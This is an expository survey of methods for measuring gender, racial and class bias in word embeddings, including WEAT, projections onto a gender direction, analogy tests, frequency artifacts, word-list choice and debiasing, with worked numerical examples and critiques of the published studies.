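WEAT compares lists with one another. To compare words with facts, Caliskan and colleagues devised a companion, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT), which gives each target word its own standardised score:

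s(w, A, B) = [mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B] / (standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all x in A and B)

The numerator is the same as WEAT's score for a single word. The denominator is the spread of that word's cosines with all the attribute words. If "librarian" is closer to all eight female words than to any of the eight male ones, it gets a high score even if the gaps are small. The score falls if the cosines are scattered. A regression then measures how well the scores match a fact about each word, such as the percentage of women in an occupation.

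This test produced the correlation of 0.90 between occupation words and the US labour statistics for 2015. The main difficulty was that official job titles often have several words, while the embedding has vectors only for single words. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues replaced each title with a broader word where they could, so that "chemical engineer" became "engineer", and dropped the rest. The result therefore applies only to the 50 occupations that could be named with a single word.

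They also tested 50 first names that Americans give to both girls and boys, such as Kelly, Taylor and Jordan. The scores correlated at 0.84 with the share of women among people with each name in the 1990 census. The researchers suspect the match was weaker than for occupations because the census data were old. Correctly associating "Kelly" with women is not really a prejudice, so the result also shows that the method detects facts about usage as readily as stereotypes.

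### The gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues took a geometric approach to the same problem. They started with 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on Google News, kept 26,377 common lower-case words and phrases, and scaled every vector to length 1. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a direction from male usage towards female usage. Projecting another word's vector onto this direction measures how far along it the word lies.

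The invented corpus with the context words "ward" and "engine" can serve again. At length 1, "she" is (0.8, 0.6), "he" is (0.6, 0.8) and "nurse" is about (0.92, 0.38). The difference between "she" and "he" is (0.2, −0.2), which has a length of 0.28. Stretching it to length 1 gives (0.71, −0.71), and the projection is the dot product:

0.92 × 0.71 − 0.38 × 0.71 ≈ 0.38

The earlier association score for "nurse" was 0.11, and dividing it by 0.28 again gives about 0.38, allowing for rounding. For a single pair of words, the projection is the difference in cosines on another scale, so both measures rank all words in the same order.

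In the Google News vectors, the occupations furthest towards "she" were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and those furthest towards "he" were "maestro", "skipper" and "protege". To see whether people would recognise these leanings, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked ten US crowd workers to label each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. They asked about stereotypes instead of the workers' own opinions because they expected opinions to vary more. The projections had a moderate rank correlation with the ratings (0.51), lower than their correlation with projections from GloVe vectors trained on web text (0.81).

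A line that rests on one pair of words inherits the quirks of both. "Man" can be a verb or an exclamation, for instance, and a regulation can "grandfather" someone in. The researchers therefore combined ten pairs:

- she–he, her–his, herself–himself
- woman–man, girl–boy, gal–guy
- daughter–son, mother–father
- female–male, Mary–John

The ten difference vectors are not parallel. Principal component analysis finds the line that fits them best, which is the one that maximizes the sum of their squared projections onto it, then the best line at right angles to the first, and so on. The first line accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences, and the second for far less. For ten random vectors, the share of variation declines much more gradually from one line to the next, so the researchers took the first line as the gender direction, g.

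They also tested the pairs on words suggested by crowd workers. Some of these words were female or male by definition, such as "waitress", and others by stereotype, such as "sewing" or "football". A word counted as correctly classified if it lay closer to the matching member of a pair. "She" and "he" correctly classified 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones. "Mary" and "John" correctly classified only 75% of the definitional words, and "female" and "male" only 75% of the stereotypical ones.

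Zero on this line is not necessarily neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that the word "male" falls on the female side, although "female" lies further along. They speculate that phrases such as "male nurse" are responsible, which would make this another effect of markedness.

### Averages and indirect links

To summarise a whole embedding, Bolukbasi and colleagues average the size of the projections over a set N of words that ought to be neutral:

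DirectBias = (1/|N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1, each word counts in proportion to its projection. With c = 0, any nonzero projection counts as 1. This setting might suit uses such as college admissions, where even a slight preference would be unacceptable.

For 327 occupations and c = 1, the result was 0.08, which the researchers take as evidence that many occupation words have a substantial gender component. For comparison, a random vector in 300 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of about 0.05 with any fixed line, so 0.08 is above chance but less than twice as high. Because the score uses absolute values, an embedding in which every occupation leaned male could also have the same score as one with an even mixture of male-leaning and female-leaning occupations.

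The gender direction can do something that a comparison of cosines cannot: estimate how much gender contributes to the similarity of two words that don't mention it. In the Google News vectors, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football". To find out why, the researchers remove from each vector its component along g, leaving w⊥ and v⊥, and see how much of the original similarity disappears:

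β(w, v) = [w · v − (w⊥ · v⊥) / (|w⊥| |v⊥|)] / (w · v)

For "receptionist" and "softball", β was 67%, so two thirds of the similarity came from the shared female association. For "pitcher" and "softball", it was −1%, which makes sense because pitchers play softball. The researchers' main aim was debiasing, which uses the same subtraction to try to remove stereotypes from an embedding.

### Analogies and the forbidden answer

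The best-known evidence of bias in embeddings is the analogy in the title of the paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". Earlier work on word2vec had shown that vector arithmetic can solve puzzles such as "man is to king as woman is to what?" The program subtracts "man" from "king", adds "woman" and finds the nearest word, "queen". It produces "homemaker" when "computer programmer" replaces "king".

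Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, object that the program was never free to give the unbiased answer. For "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", the standard method looks for the word d with the highest value of

cos(d, doctor) − cos(d, man) + cos(d, woman)

The code, however, excludes "man", "doctor" and "woman" from the search. "Doctor" cannot win, even though it is arguably the correct answer. Nissim and colleagues lifted the ban and ran the queries again:

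| Query | Input words excluded | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

Because of this objection, the analogy cannot prove that the vectors rule out female programmers. But the objection does not show that they treat women and men alike, because a search without the ban returns an input word for almost any question. On a standard set of analogies with known answers, accuracy fell from 74% to 21% once the program could return input words, and it would typically answer that man is to king as woman is to king. That answer does not show that the embedding has no link between "queen" and "woman".

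Some invented cosines show why the input word is so hard to beat:

| Candidate | cos with "doctor" | cos with "woman" | cos with "man" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| nurse | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

In the analogy "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", "doctor" has an advantage because its cosine with itself is 1, while its cosine with "nurse" is 0.60. "Nurse" leans towards "woman" by 0.15 and "doctor" leans towards "man" by 0.05, a difference of 0.20, but "nurse" would need a difference of more than 0.40 to score higher. If the program is banned from returning words in the question, it must name some other word. Without the ban, it mostly returns a word from the question. A projection directly measures how strongly "doctor" leans towards men, which neither answer does.

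Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the standard search excludes the input word, and most of their analogies come from a different method. It starts from "she" and "he" and scores every pair of words x and y by cos(she − he, x − y), provided that the distance between x and y is at most 1. The score is high when the step from y to x points in the same direction as the step from "he" to "she". Because the researchers choose only the starting pair, they have less opportunity to search for a shocking answer. Of the 150 highest-scoring pairs, at least five of ten crowd workers judged 29 to reflect a stereotype, including "sewing" with "carpentry" and "nurse" with "surgeon", and 72 to be appropriate, such as "queen" with "king".

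This generator can't pair a word with itself either, since the difference would be zero. Its output also depends on settings that have no correct value. When Nissim and colleagues applied the formula to the "doctor" query with the original threshold and a vocabulary of the 50,000 most frequent words, they got "midwife". They got "nurse" with 10,000 words and "gynecologist" with 100,000. The 50,000-word vocabulary had excluded "gynecologist", which ranks 51,839th by frequency, and "computer programmer". At 50,000 words, a threshold of 0.8 gave "doctors" and one of 1.2 gave "woman".

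It can also be unclear what counts as a fair answer to an analogy. If man is to doctor as woman is to "gynecologist", the answer may reflect who the patients are instead of who the doctors are. When Nissim and colleagues replaced "woman" with "dog", they got "veterinarian", which clearly reflects who the patients are.

Selective reporting is another problem. Thomas Manzini and colleagues meant to ask what "caucasian" is to if "black" is to "criminal", but accidentally asked the question the other way round. The answer, "police", still seemed to confirm the stereotype when they reported it in the intended order. They corrected the mistake in later versions of their paper. When Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce one of the new analogies, in which "muslim" led to "warzone", "warzone" ranked 7,172nd on average in the list of answers. This may not be an exact repetition, because Manzini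 and colleagues hadn't made clear which algorithm they used, but readers of the original couldn't have known that the ranking mattered.

Nissim and colleagues don't dispute that embeddings contain human biases. Their objection also doesn't apply to the projections or the WEAT results, since neither involves searching for a missing word.

### Distances to group averages

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, use distances instead of angles. They average the vectors of each group's words to get one vector per group, v₁ and v₂. For a list M of neutral words, such as occupations, the relative norm difference is

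Σ ( |w − v₁| − |w − v₂| ), summed over every w in M

where |w − v₁| is the straight-line distance between the word and the first group. If the word is nearer to the second group, the difference is positive. Dividing the sum by the number of words gives an average, which is easier to compare between lists of different lengths.

In the ward-and-engine example, "nurse" is 0.53 from "he" and 0.25 from "she", a difference of 0.28. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between two words is 2 minus twice their cosine. A little algebra then gives

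|w − v₁| − |w − v₂| = 2 [cos(w, v₂) − cos(w, v₁)] / ( |w − v₁| + |w − v₂| )

The score is the same difference in cosines divided by the sum of the two distances. When that sum is about the same for every word, the two measures are almost interchangeable. Garg and colleagues found correlations of 0.973 to 0.999 between the two in the embeddings and word lists they compared.

The averaging step can still introduce an offset. The average of several unit vectors is shorter than 1, and it gets shorter as the group's words differ more. If one group's average has length 0.9 and another's has length 0.7, a word at right angles to both has no association with either group, but its distance is 1.35 from the first average and 1.22 from the second, so it seems more associated with the second group. Rescaling the averages to length 1 prevents this. A correlation wouldn't reveal the offset, because adding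 a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. Garg and colleagues checked that the scatter within most of their groups stayed fairly steady over time, which makes a false trend less likely.

The measure extends to three groups. The score for group 1 compares its distance with the average distance of the other two:

bias(group 1) = Σ [ ½( |w − v₂| + |w − v₃| ) − |w − v₁| ]

A positive score now indicates closeness to the group in brackets. If an occupation's distances from the three groups are 1.10, 1.20 and 1.30, its scores are 0.15, 0 and −0.15. The three scores always add up to zero.

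An occupation can also score highly for two groups. At distances of 1.10, 1.10 and 1.30, the scores are 0.10, 0.10 and −0.20, so the occupation scores positively for two groups only because it is far from the third. Garg and colleagues found this with "mason", which ranked among the ten occupations closest to Hispanic surnames and the ten closest to White surnames, with Asian surnames as the third group. They left Black Americans out because their method of choosing surnames produced almost the same list for Black and White Americans.

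### Groups defined by two traits at once

All of these scores treat women as one group and Black people as another. Stereotypes of Black women may differ from those of women or Black people in general, and the same applies to other combinations, such as rich women or poor men. Researchers call these combinations intersectional. They are hard to represent in a static embedding, which has no single vector for "Black women".

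Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, propose Flexible Intersectional Stereotype Extraction. They use 12 words for each of six groups, arranged in three pairs: men and women, Black and White, and rich and poor. For each pair, they calculate an occupation or trait's mean cosine with each group's words and subtract one mean from the other, which gives the same score as s(w, A, B) in WEAT. They use the score from one pair as the occupation or trait's horizontal coordinate and the score from another as its vertical coordinate.

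Suppose that "kind" has a mean cosine of 0.30 with the words for rich and 0.22 with the words for poor. Its mean cosine is 0.28 with the words for men and 0.31 with the words for women. The differences give it coordinates of 0.08 towards rich and 0.03 towards women, so it falls in the quadrant for rich women. The researchers count the words in each quadrant and examine what types of words they are.

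They first tried the method on 143 occupations, using the same GloVe vectors as the ten WEAT tests, and compared the result with US labour statistics.

| Group | Share of occupations in the vectors | Share in the labour statistics |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 59% | 48% |
| White women | 20% | 37% |
| Black men | 12% | 10% |
| Black women | 9% | 5% |

Charlesworth and colleagues treat these shares as matching because the difference was not statistically significant. That is a generous interpretation, given a p-value of 0.06 and a 17-point gap for White women. The shares also depend on a cut-off, since an occupation counted as White only if the White share of its workforce exceeded the Black share by more than 50 points.

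For individual occupations, the vectors and the statistics agreed on the quadrant 57% of the time for gender and race, 47% for gender and class, and 51% for race and class. The researchers report that none of these rates differs significantly from chance. But their test statistics correspond to a chance rate of 50%, which is too high for a choice among four quadrants. If the occupations in the table above were matched at random, about 37% would agree. The method therefore did better than the reported test implies, though it still misplaced nearly half of the occupations. Among occupations with a clear majority on each dimension, such as those with under 30% or over 70% women, the rate rose to about 70%.

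### Traits by race, gender and class

The main results cover 100 personality adjectives, 50 strongly positive and 50 strongly negative. The table gives the percentage of traits in each quadrant for three static embeddings and for one way of extracting vectors from BERT. fastText is another program for training static vectors.

| Group | GloVe, web text | GloVe, Wikipedia | fastText, Wikipedia | BERT |
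|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 59 | 46 | 40 | 26 |
| White women | 30 | 21 | 24 | 61 |
| Black men | 6 | 10 | 15 | 7 |
| Black women | 5 | 23 | 21 | 6 |

Charlesworth and colleagues emphasise that in web text White men have 59% of the traits, while Black women have 5%. White men lead in all three static embeddings, so that result is fairly robust. The very low share for Black women is not robust, because they have more than a fifth of the traits in both Wikipedia embeddings.

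The results differed for BERT, where white women had the most traits, with 45% to 61% depending on how the researchers extracted the vectors. To obtain these vectors, they inserted the group words into short sentences such as "This is a rich black man" and averaged over the results. They suggest that BERT processes the group words jointly and gives more prominence to unexpected combinations of high and low status, but say that later work must identify the cause.

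To compare the content of the stereotypes, the researchers standardised the scores along each dimension so that the quadrants had similar numbers of traits. Class then made the largest difference. In web text, 78% of the traits for rich White people were positive, compared with 69% for rich Black people, 26% for poor White people and 21% for poor Black people. The gap between rich and poor was wider for women (78% and 18%) than for men (70% and 28%). "Poor" can also mean "bad", which may explain some of the class difference, although the lists also contain less ambiguous words, such as "affluent" and "impoverished".

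The raw counts depend on where zero lies, and a general offset, perhaps due to how frequent the group words are, could push most traits into one quadrant. Standardising the scores removes this offset, but it also removes any real imbalance in the number of traits, so standardised scores cannot be used to check the 59%.

The method also assumes that the stereotype of a combined group is the sum of the stereotypes of its component groups. A trait can fall in the quadrant for Black women only if it leans towards both Black people and women in general. If writers apply an adjective to Black women but not to Black men or White women, the method may put it in the wrong quadrant or close to the centre. Charlesworth and colleagues acknowledge this limit. It is serious because stereotypes that belong only to the combination are a main reason for studying intersectional groups.

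### What the scores can express

Most scores start from the same difference in cosines, so they usually place the same group closer to any single word. They differ in what information they keep when combining many words.

| Score | What it can express | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT effect size | How cleanly two lists of words separate | How large the gap in cosines is, or which list causes it |
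| WEFAT | How one word leans, for comparison with a fact about it | An excess over the fact, unless converted to the same units |
| Projection onto a gender direction | How one word leans, and how much gender links two other words | Groups without clear pairs of opposite words |
| Relative norm difference | The lean of a whole list, with two or three groups | Opposite leanings within the list, which cancel out |
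| Intersectional extraction | The position of a word on two dimensions | Stereotypes found only in the combined group |

WEAT discards the most information about the scores. If the four scores in the worked example were ten times smaller, at 0.010, 0.006, −0.008 and −0.004, the effect size would still be 1.67, because the difference in means and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. Adding 0.20 to every original score would also leave the effect size unchanged. The career words would then score 0.30 and 0.26 and the family words 0.12 and 0.16, so all four would lean male, whereas the family words originally leaned female. Finding out whether a text links women with family, or only links men more strongly with careers, therefore requires looking at the scores of the individual words.

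Every score in the table is also relative. If "lazy" is equally close to the words for two groups, its score in a comparison of those groups is zero, whether writers call both groups lazy or neither.

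## What the scores miss and what distorts them

The cosine between two word vectors should reflect how similarly writers use the two words, but it also depends on how common the words are. A score built from cosines depends on which words a researcher picks to represent a group. A score based on a gender direction also misses much of the gender information in an embedding, because that information lies outside the direction.

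### Common and rare words

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, showed that cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the vectors' lengths to cancel the effect of frequency, can itself create an association. In an idealised word2vec embedding, the dot product of two vectors reflects the words' PMI, and each vector's length depends on its word's frequency. If "door" has the same PMI with "he" and "she", its dot products with them are equal, but its cosines are equal only if the two pronouns are equally common.

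Suppose "door" has length 2 and a dot product of 3 with both "he" and "she". The more common pronoun, "he", has length 5, and "she" has length 4. The cosines are 3/(2 × 5) = 0.30 with "he" and 3/(2 × 4) = 0.375 with "she", so "door" seems to lean female. If both dot products were −3, it would seem to lean male, so the algebra alone doesn't determine the direction of the error.

Ethayarajh and colleagues suspected that the problem often goes unnoticed because paired male and female words tend to appear about equally often. In English Wikipedia, "boy" and "girl" do, but "he" appears 11.8 million times and "she" only 3.5 million.

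In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) measured how gender bias scores vary with word frequency. They trained word2vec and GloVe on Wikipedia and scored 222,144 words by their mean cosine similarity to eight female words minus their mean cosine similarity to eight male words. Common words leaned male on average in both embeddings, and rare words leaned female in GloVe.

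To rule out the possibility that writers use common words more often in male contexts, the researchers shuffled all the words in the corpus at random, which keeps each word's frequency but destroys its contexts, and retrained the embeddings. They repeated this five times and averaged the scores. Words that occurred more than about 10,000 times still leaned strongly male, even though the shuffled text contained no associations.

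A companion study, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022), offers an explanation. In shuffled text, common words meet nearly the same broad mix of neighbours, so training moves their vectors close together. The vectors of rare words receive few updates and remain more scattered. Since "he" is more common than "she", other common words tend to be closer to "he". Similarity depended on frequency in all 78 combinations of training settings that the researchers tried. Straight-line distances had the same problem as cosines, so the relative norm difference may also be distorted.

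In the same study, researchers then randomly deleted Wikipedia sentences containing "he" until 1 million, 100,000 or 10,000 uses remained, while the frequency of "she" hardly changed. Random deletion doesn't change the typical contexts of "he", so a good measure should give roughly the same scores. In GloVe, common words moved towards "she" as "he" became rarer, and rare words moved towards "he". When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" leaned further towards "she" than "hostess" did, and "lioness" could lean further towards "he" than "wrestler". In word2vec, only the scores of common words shifted noticeably. Tests with "african" and "european", and with "rich" and "poor", gave similar results.

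When "he" appears 10,000 times, "she" is about 330 times as common, a ratio no ordinary corpus would have. The experiment therefore demonstrates the mechanism but overstates the error a researcher should expect. The shuffled corpora are better evidence of the likely size of that error because they keep the real ratio of about 3.4 to 1.

WEAT partly protects against distortion from word frequency because it subtracts one target list's average score from the other's. If frequency moves career words and family words towards "he" by the same amount, the shift cancels out, but not if one list is much more common than the other.

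### Correcting for frequency

Researchers can choose male and female words of similar frequency, or duplicate documents until the frequencies match. Either is feasible for one pair of words but difficult for two lists of eight. The alternative is to go back to counts and subtract one PMI from another:

PMI(x, A) − PMI(x, B) = log [ P(x | A) / P(x | B) ]

P(x | A) is the probability of finding the word x near a word from list A. In the earlier invented corpus of a million sentences, "nurse" had a PMI of 2 with "she" and 0 with "he". The difference of 2 means a sentence with "she" is four times as likely to contain "nurse" as a sentence with "he".

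In Valentini and colleagues' tests, this score did not clearly depend on word frequency, though it leaned slightly male throughout, even in the shuffled text. Like PMI, it is erratic for rare words. It also counts only words that appear near each other, so it has the same markedness problem with "male nurse".

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed a compromise, the relational inner product association (RIPA). It projects a word onto a line between paired words, as gender-direction scores do, but keeps the word's vector at its original length. For a single pair in an idealised word2vec embedding, the result is the log ratio above multiplied by a constant. The frequencies of the paired words can change that constant but not the sign. But real embeddings reproduce their counts imperfectly, and none of these studies ran the shuffling test on RIPA. The method also requires word pairs, which many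 groups lack. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) leaves RIPA out of one set of tests because different pairings can change the scores significantly.

Because RIPA and the log ratio are on the same scale, Ethayarajh and colleagues could compare a word's association in the corpus with its association in the embedding. They did this for word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia:

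| Words | Average strength in the corpus | Average strength in the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 164 words gendered by definition, such as "queen" | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| 68 stereotyped words, such as "nurse" | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 200 other words, chosen at random | 0.125 | 0.119 |

The embedding strengthened the gender associations of stereotyped words but left those of random words about the same on average, probably because of shared contexts. The comparison relies on estimated constants, but a wrong constant would have inflated the associations of the random words too. A selection effect is harder to rule out, because the stereotyped words came from analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues had generated with another embedding, and such a list favours words that embeddings score as extreme.

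### Word lists

Most researchers take at least some of their word lists from earlier work. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research and six borrowed them from psychology or other social sciences, often without checking that the words suited the new corpus.

To see how much the choice of word list matters, Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar asking whether reviewers of romance novels portray women more negatively than reviewers of history and biography do. They trained embeddings on Goodreads reviews of each kind and measured how close six published lists of female words lay to a list of unpleasant words. The six lists gave similar results for romance but widely varying results for history and biography, so the scholar would find a clear difference between the genres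 with some lists and none with others.

Some of this disagreement is expected because the lists don't all define women the same way. One consists mainly of pronouns and common nouns. Another includes "nun", "heroine" and "businesswoman", and a third contains only stereotypically female jobs, such as "nanny" and "hairdresser". But each had appeared in a published paper as a list of female words, and a reader who saw only the final score couldn't tell which kind the researcher used.

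Some word lists include words that already carry the association being measured. One list for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", so it would associate housework with women even in a text where men did all the cleaning. A list for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled", which builds in a judgement about weight and age. The unpleasant words that Caliskan and colleagues used include "cancer" and "divorce", which may appear more often with certain groups.

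Two lists can also be too similar to separate. The lists of Black and White surnames that Garg and colleagues derived from US records share 19 of their 20 names. Antoniak and Mimno ranked the whole vocabulary along a line between each pair of lists and measured how far apart the lists fell, on a scale from 0 to 1. Career and family words scored 0.93, and the surname lists scored 0.05.

Methods that use word pairs are also sensitive to how the words are paired. With the ten original gender pairs, such as "she" and "he", one line accounted for most of the consistent variation in New York Times articles. When Antoniak and Mimno paired the same 20 words at random, no line stood out. But for words about social class, random pairs fitted a single line better than sensible pairs such as "richest" and "poorest". A good fit therefore doesn't guarantee that the line represents the intended concept.

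Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that the choice of words can reverse a WEAT result. Using one word for each gender, they found that "door" was more male than "curtain" when the gender words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both effect sizes were 2.0, the maximum, because the difference between two scores is always twice their standard deviation.

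The paper also describes both results as highly significant, which is misleading. Its p-values are 0 because the calculation leaves out the original split of the words. With only two words, including that split gives a p-value of at least 0.5. The reversal is real, but a test with eight or more words on each side is much harder to rig.

Using longer word lists can also shrink the measured effect. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) repeated a test of gendered names with more names and found that male and female names were much less separated than earlier results suggested.

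Durrheim and colleagues view the scores more favourably, citing studies that retrained embeddings on random samples of the same text and got almost the same result each time. In one, the 90% interval for the position of "rugged" and "delicate" on a gender scale ran only from 0.213 to 0.224. This shows that the scores are reproducible, but every sample shares the same word list and much the same word frequencies, so an error from either would recur.

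Their evidence on validity is more persuasive. In an embedding trained on Google News, projections correlated with people's ratings of 54 words at 0.88 for gender, 0.70 for race and 0.52 for class. Scores that mostly reflected word frequency would be unlikely to match human judgement that well. Yet a correlation can't reveal an error that shifts every score equally, and it doesn't show whether other word lists would work as well. Antoniak and Mimno advise defining the concept, trying alternative lists and publishing every word.

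### Names and regional attitudes

Names combine the problems of frequency and word choice. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether WEAT could measure how racial attitudes vary across the United States, using 1.12 billion tweets from 214 metropolitan areas.

Most areas had too few tweets to train a good embedding from scratch, so the researchers trained a base model on a mixture of tweets from all the areas, then continued training a separate copy on 500,000 tweets from each area. They ran WEAT on every copy, using the names and the pleasant and unpleasant words from Caliskan and colleagues, and averaged the results over five repetitions. A higher score meant Black names lay closer to unpleasant words, relative to White names.

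They then compared the scores with five other measures for each area. The table gives standardised coefficients, which are on the same scale as correlations when there are no controls. The standard controls included poverty, education and population density.

| Measure | No controls | Standard controls | Controlling for the relative frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias (IAT) | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
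| Explicit bias | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

All the coefficients in the first two columns were statistically significant, but none in the last column were. Researchers who used only the standard controls would have reported a robust link between language and attitudes.

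Areas where Black names seemed to have worse associations had less racial resentment and less segregation, the opposite of what a measure of hostility should show. van Loon and colleagues propose that the scores mainly reflect how rare the names are. People use negative words less often than positive ones, and embeddings tend to place rare words near each other, so rare names end up closer to unpleasant words whatever people write about those who have them. Black names are rarer on Twitter in areas where fewer Black people live, and the Black share of an area's population accounted for more than half of the variation in the names' relative frequency.

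This is also a case in which WEAT's double subtraction fails, because both the names and the attribute words differ in frequency.

Van Loon and colleagues call the detected bias "a complete methodological artifact". Their evidence is strong but indirect, because they didn't change the frequency of the names and retrain, as the Wikipedia experiment did with "he". If hostile writers also mention Black people less, controlling for name frequency would remove some real signal too. The coefficient for segregation was the same with the name control as with the standard controls, so that relationship weakened but didn't disappear.

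The result also concerns differences between regions. It makes Caliskan and colleagues' test of names harder to interpret, because the names in two lists of the same length can differ in frequency, but it doesn't show that the association they found in web text is entirely due to frequency. Researchers who compare regions should at least report the frequency of the names and control for it.

### How hard debiasing works

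Even a score free of frequency effects can miss associations. The clearest evidence comes from attempts to remove gender from an embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues designed hard debiasing, which finds the gender direction g and then applies two more steps.

The first step, neutralising, applies to words that ought to have no gender, such as "nurse". It subtracts the part of the vector that lies along g and stretches what is left, w⊥, back to length 1:

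w becomes w⊥ / |w⊥|

The second step, equalising, applies to pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". These should keep their difference in gender but have no other differences. The program averages the two vectors and removes the part of the average along g, leaving μ⊥. It then places the two words at equal distances on either side:

μ⊥ + √(1 − |μ⊥|²) g  and  μ⊥ − √(1 − |μ⊥|²) g

In this invented example, each word's vector has three numbers, and the first is its position along g. "Grandmother" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), "grandfather" is (−0.6, 0, 0.8) and "babysit" is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). Neutralising changes "babysit" to (0, 0.8, 0.6). Equalising changes the grandparents to (0.82, 0.4, 0.4) and (−0.82, 0.4, 0.4).

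| Cosine of "babysit" with | "grandmother" | "grandfather" |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| After neutralising | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| After equalising as well | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Neutralising a word alone still leaves it closer to one of "grandmother" and "grandfather" than to the other, because the two also differ in ways that the gender direction g doesn't capture. Equalising closes this gap but also removes useful distinctions, such as the verb sense that "grandfather" has and "grandmother" lacks. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offer a softer version that reduces the gender component while keeping the original similarities as far as possible, but it removed less bias.

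Crowd workers judged 19% of the 150 highest-scoring analogies to be stereotyped before hard debiasing and 6% after. Performance on standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed.

The method requires a list of words that should keep their gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues compiled 218 from dictionary definitions and trained a classifier to find more, which gave 6,449 in a vocabulary of 3 million. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the longer list included "wolf cub" but left out "godfather". They also checked which existing analogies remained, instead of generating new ones. Among strongly gendered analogies, 80% of the stereotyped ones remained but only 16.5% of the appropriate ones. When they used the same subtraction but chose the words their own way, the figures were 36.7% and 94.9%, so the difference came from the word list.

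### What remains after the direction is gone

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether gender could still be recovered from vectors that hard debiasing had neutralised. They took the 500 words that leaned furthest towards each gender in the original embedding, excluding words listed as gendered by definition. A standard clustering program, given no gender labels, then sorted the debiased vectors into two groups. The groups matched the words' original leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. Random sorting would match about half the time.

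A classifier trained on 1,000 strongly leaning words and tested on another 4,000 identified the original leaning of 88.9% of the debiased words, compared with 98.3% before debiasing.

A word's original gender leaning can be recovered because neutralising changes the word's similarity to "she" and "he" but barely changes its similarity to most other words. After neutralising, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg therefore suggested measuring a word's gender association by the share of its nearest neighbours that originally leaned male. After debiasing, this share still correlated at 0.61 with the original projections of occupation words, down from 0.75.

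The clustering result can't distinguish shared stereotypes from shared topics, so some of the grouping may not reflect stereotypes. The words that leaned furthest towards "she" included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and those that leaned furthest towards "he" included "rookie" and "training camp". Even if a program could remove gender perfectly, clothing and childcare terms would still form one cluster and sports terms another, because their subjects differ.

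This objection applies less to the WEAT results on the debiased vectors. Male names were still closer to career words and female names to family words. The tests comparing mathematics and science with the arts were also still significant, though barely so for science (p = 0.047).

Ethayarajh and colleagues had proved that subtracting a gender subspace can be equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus. Their proof doesn't contradict these findings, because it covers only the word pairs used to define the subspace. An embedding made neutral between "man" and "woman" may still be more strongly associated with "policeman" than with "policewoman". The proof also requires unnormalised vectors, perfect reconstruction of the counts and the removal of every direction the pairs span.

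A more thorough method trains a classifier to detect gender, removes the direction it uses, and repeats the process. *Is She Even Relevant?* (Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove, 2026) describes this method and the finding behind it, that gender information is spread over hundreds of directions. Gender was also spread over many dimensions in their own Dutch version of BERT. This method removes information that a straight boundary can detect, but a classifier with a curved boundary, such as the one Gonen and Goldberg used, might still find some.

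A word can have a projection of zero on the gender direction and still carry gender associations, so an auditor can't certify a debiased embedding by measuring projections on the direction that the debiasing removed. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a résumé classifier could still learn to favour men from the remaining patterns, though they didn't test one. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) gives reason not to infer a system's behaviour from its vectors alone.

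### False levels and false trends

An error distorts historical comparisons when its size changes over time, because it can make a stable stereotype appear to strengthen or weaken. If an error instead adds 0.03 to the score in every decade, each score is wrong but the change between decades is right.

Word frequency is the most likely source of a false trend, because the relative frequency of male and female words can change over time. Suppose writers associate an occupation equally with men and women throughout a century, but "he" is four times as common as "she" in early books, which shifts the occupation's score 0.06 towards men. If the ratio is closer to even in later books and the shift is only 0.02, a researcher would see a male stereotype fade by two thirds although none existed. Similarly, if immigration or fashion makes a group's names more common, the group's associations may seem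 to improve even if writers' attitudes stay the same.

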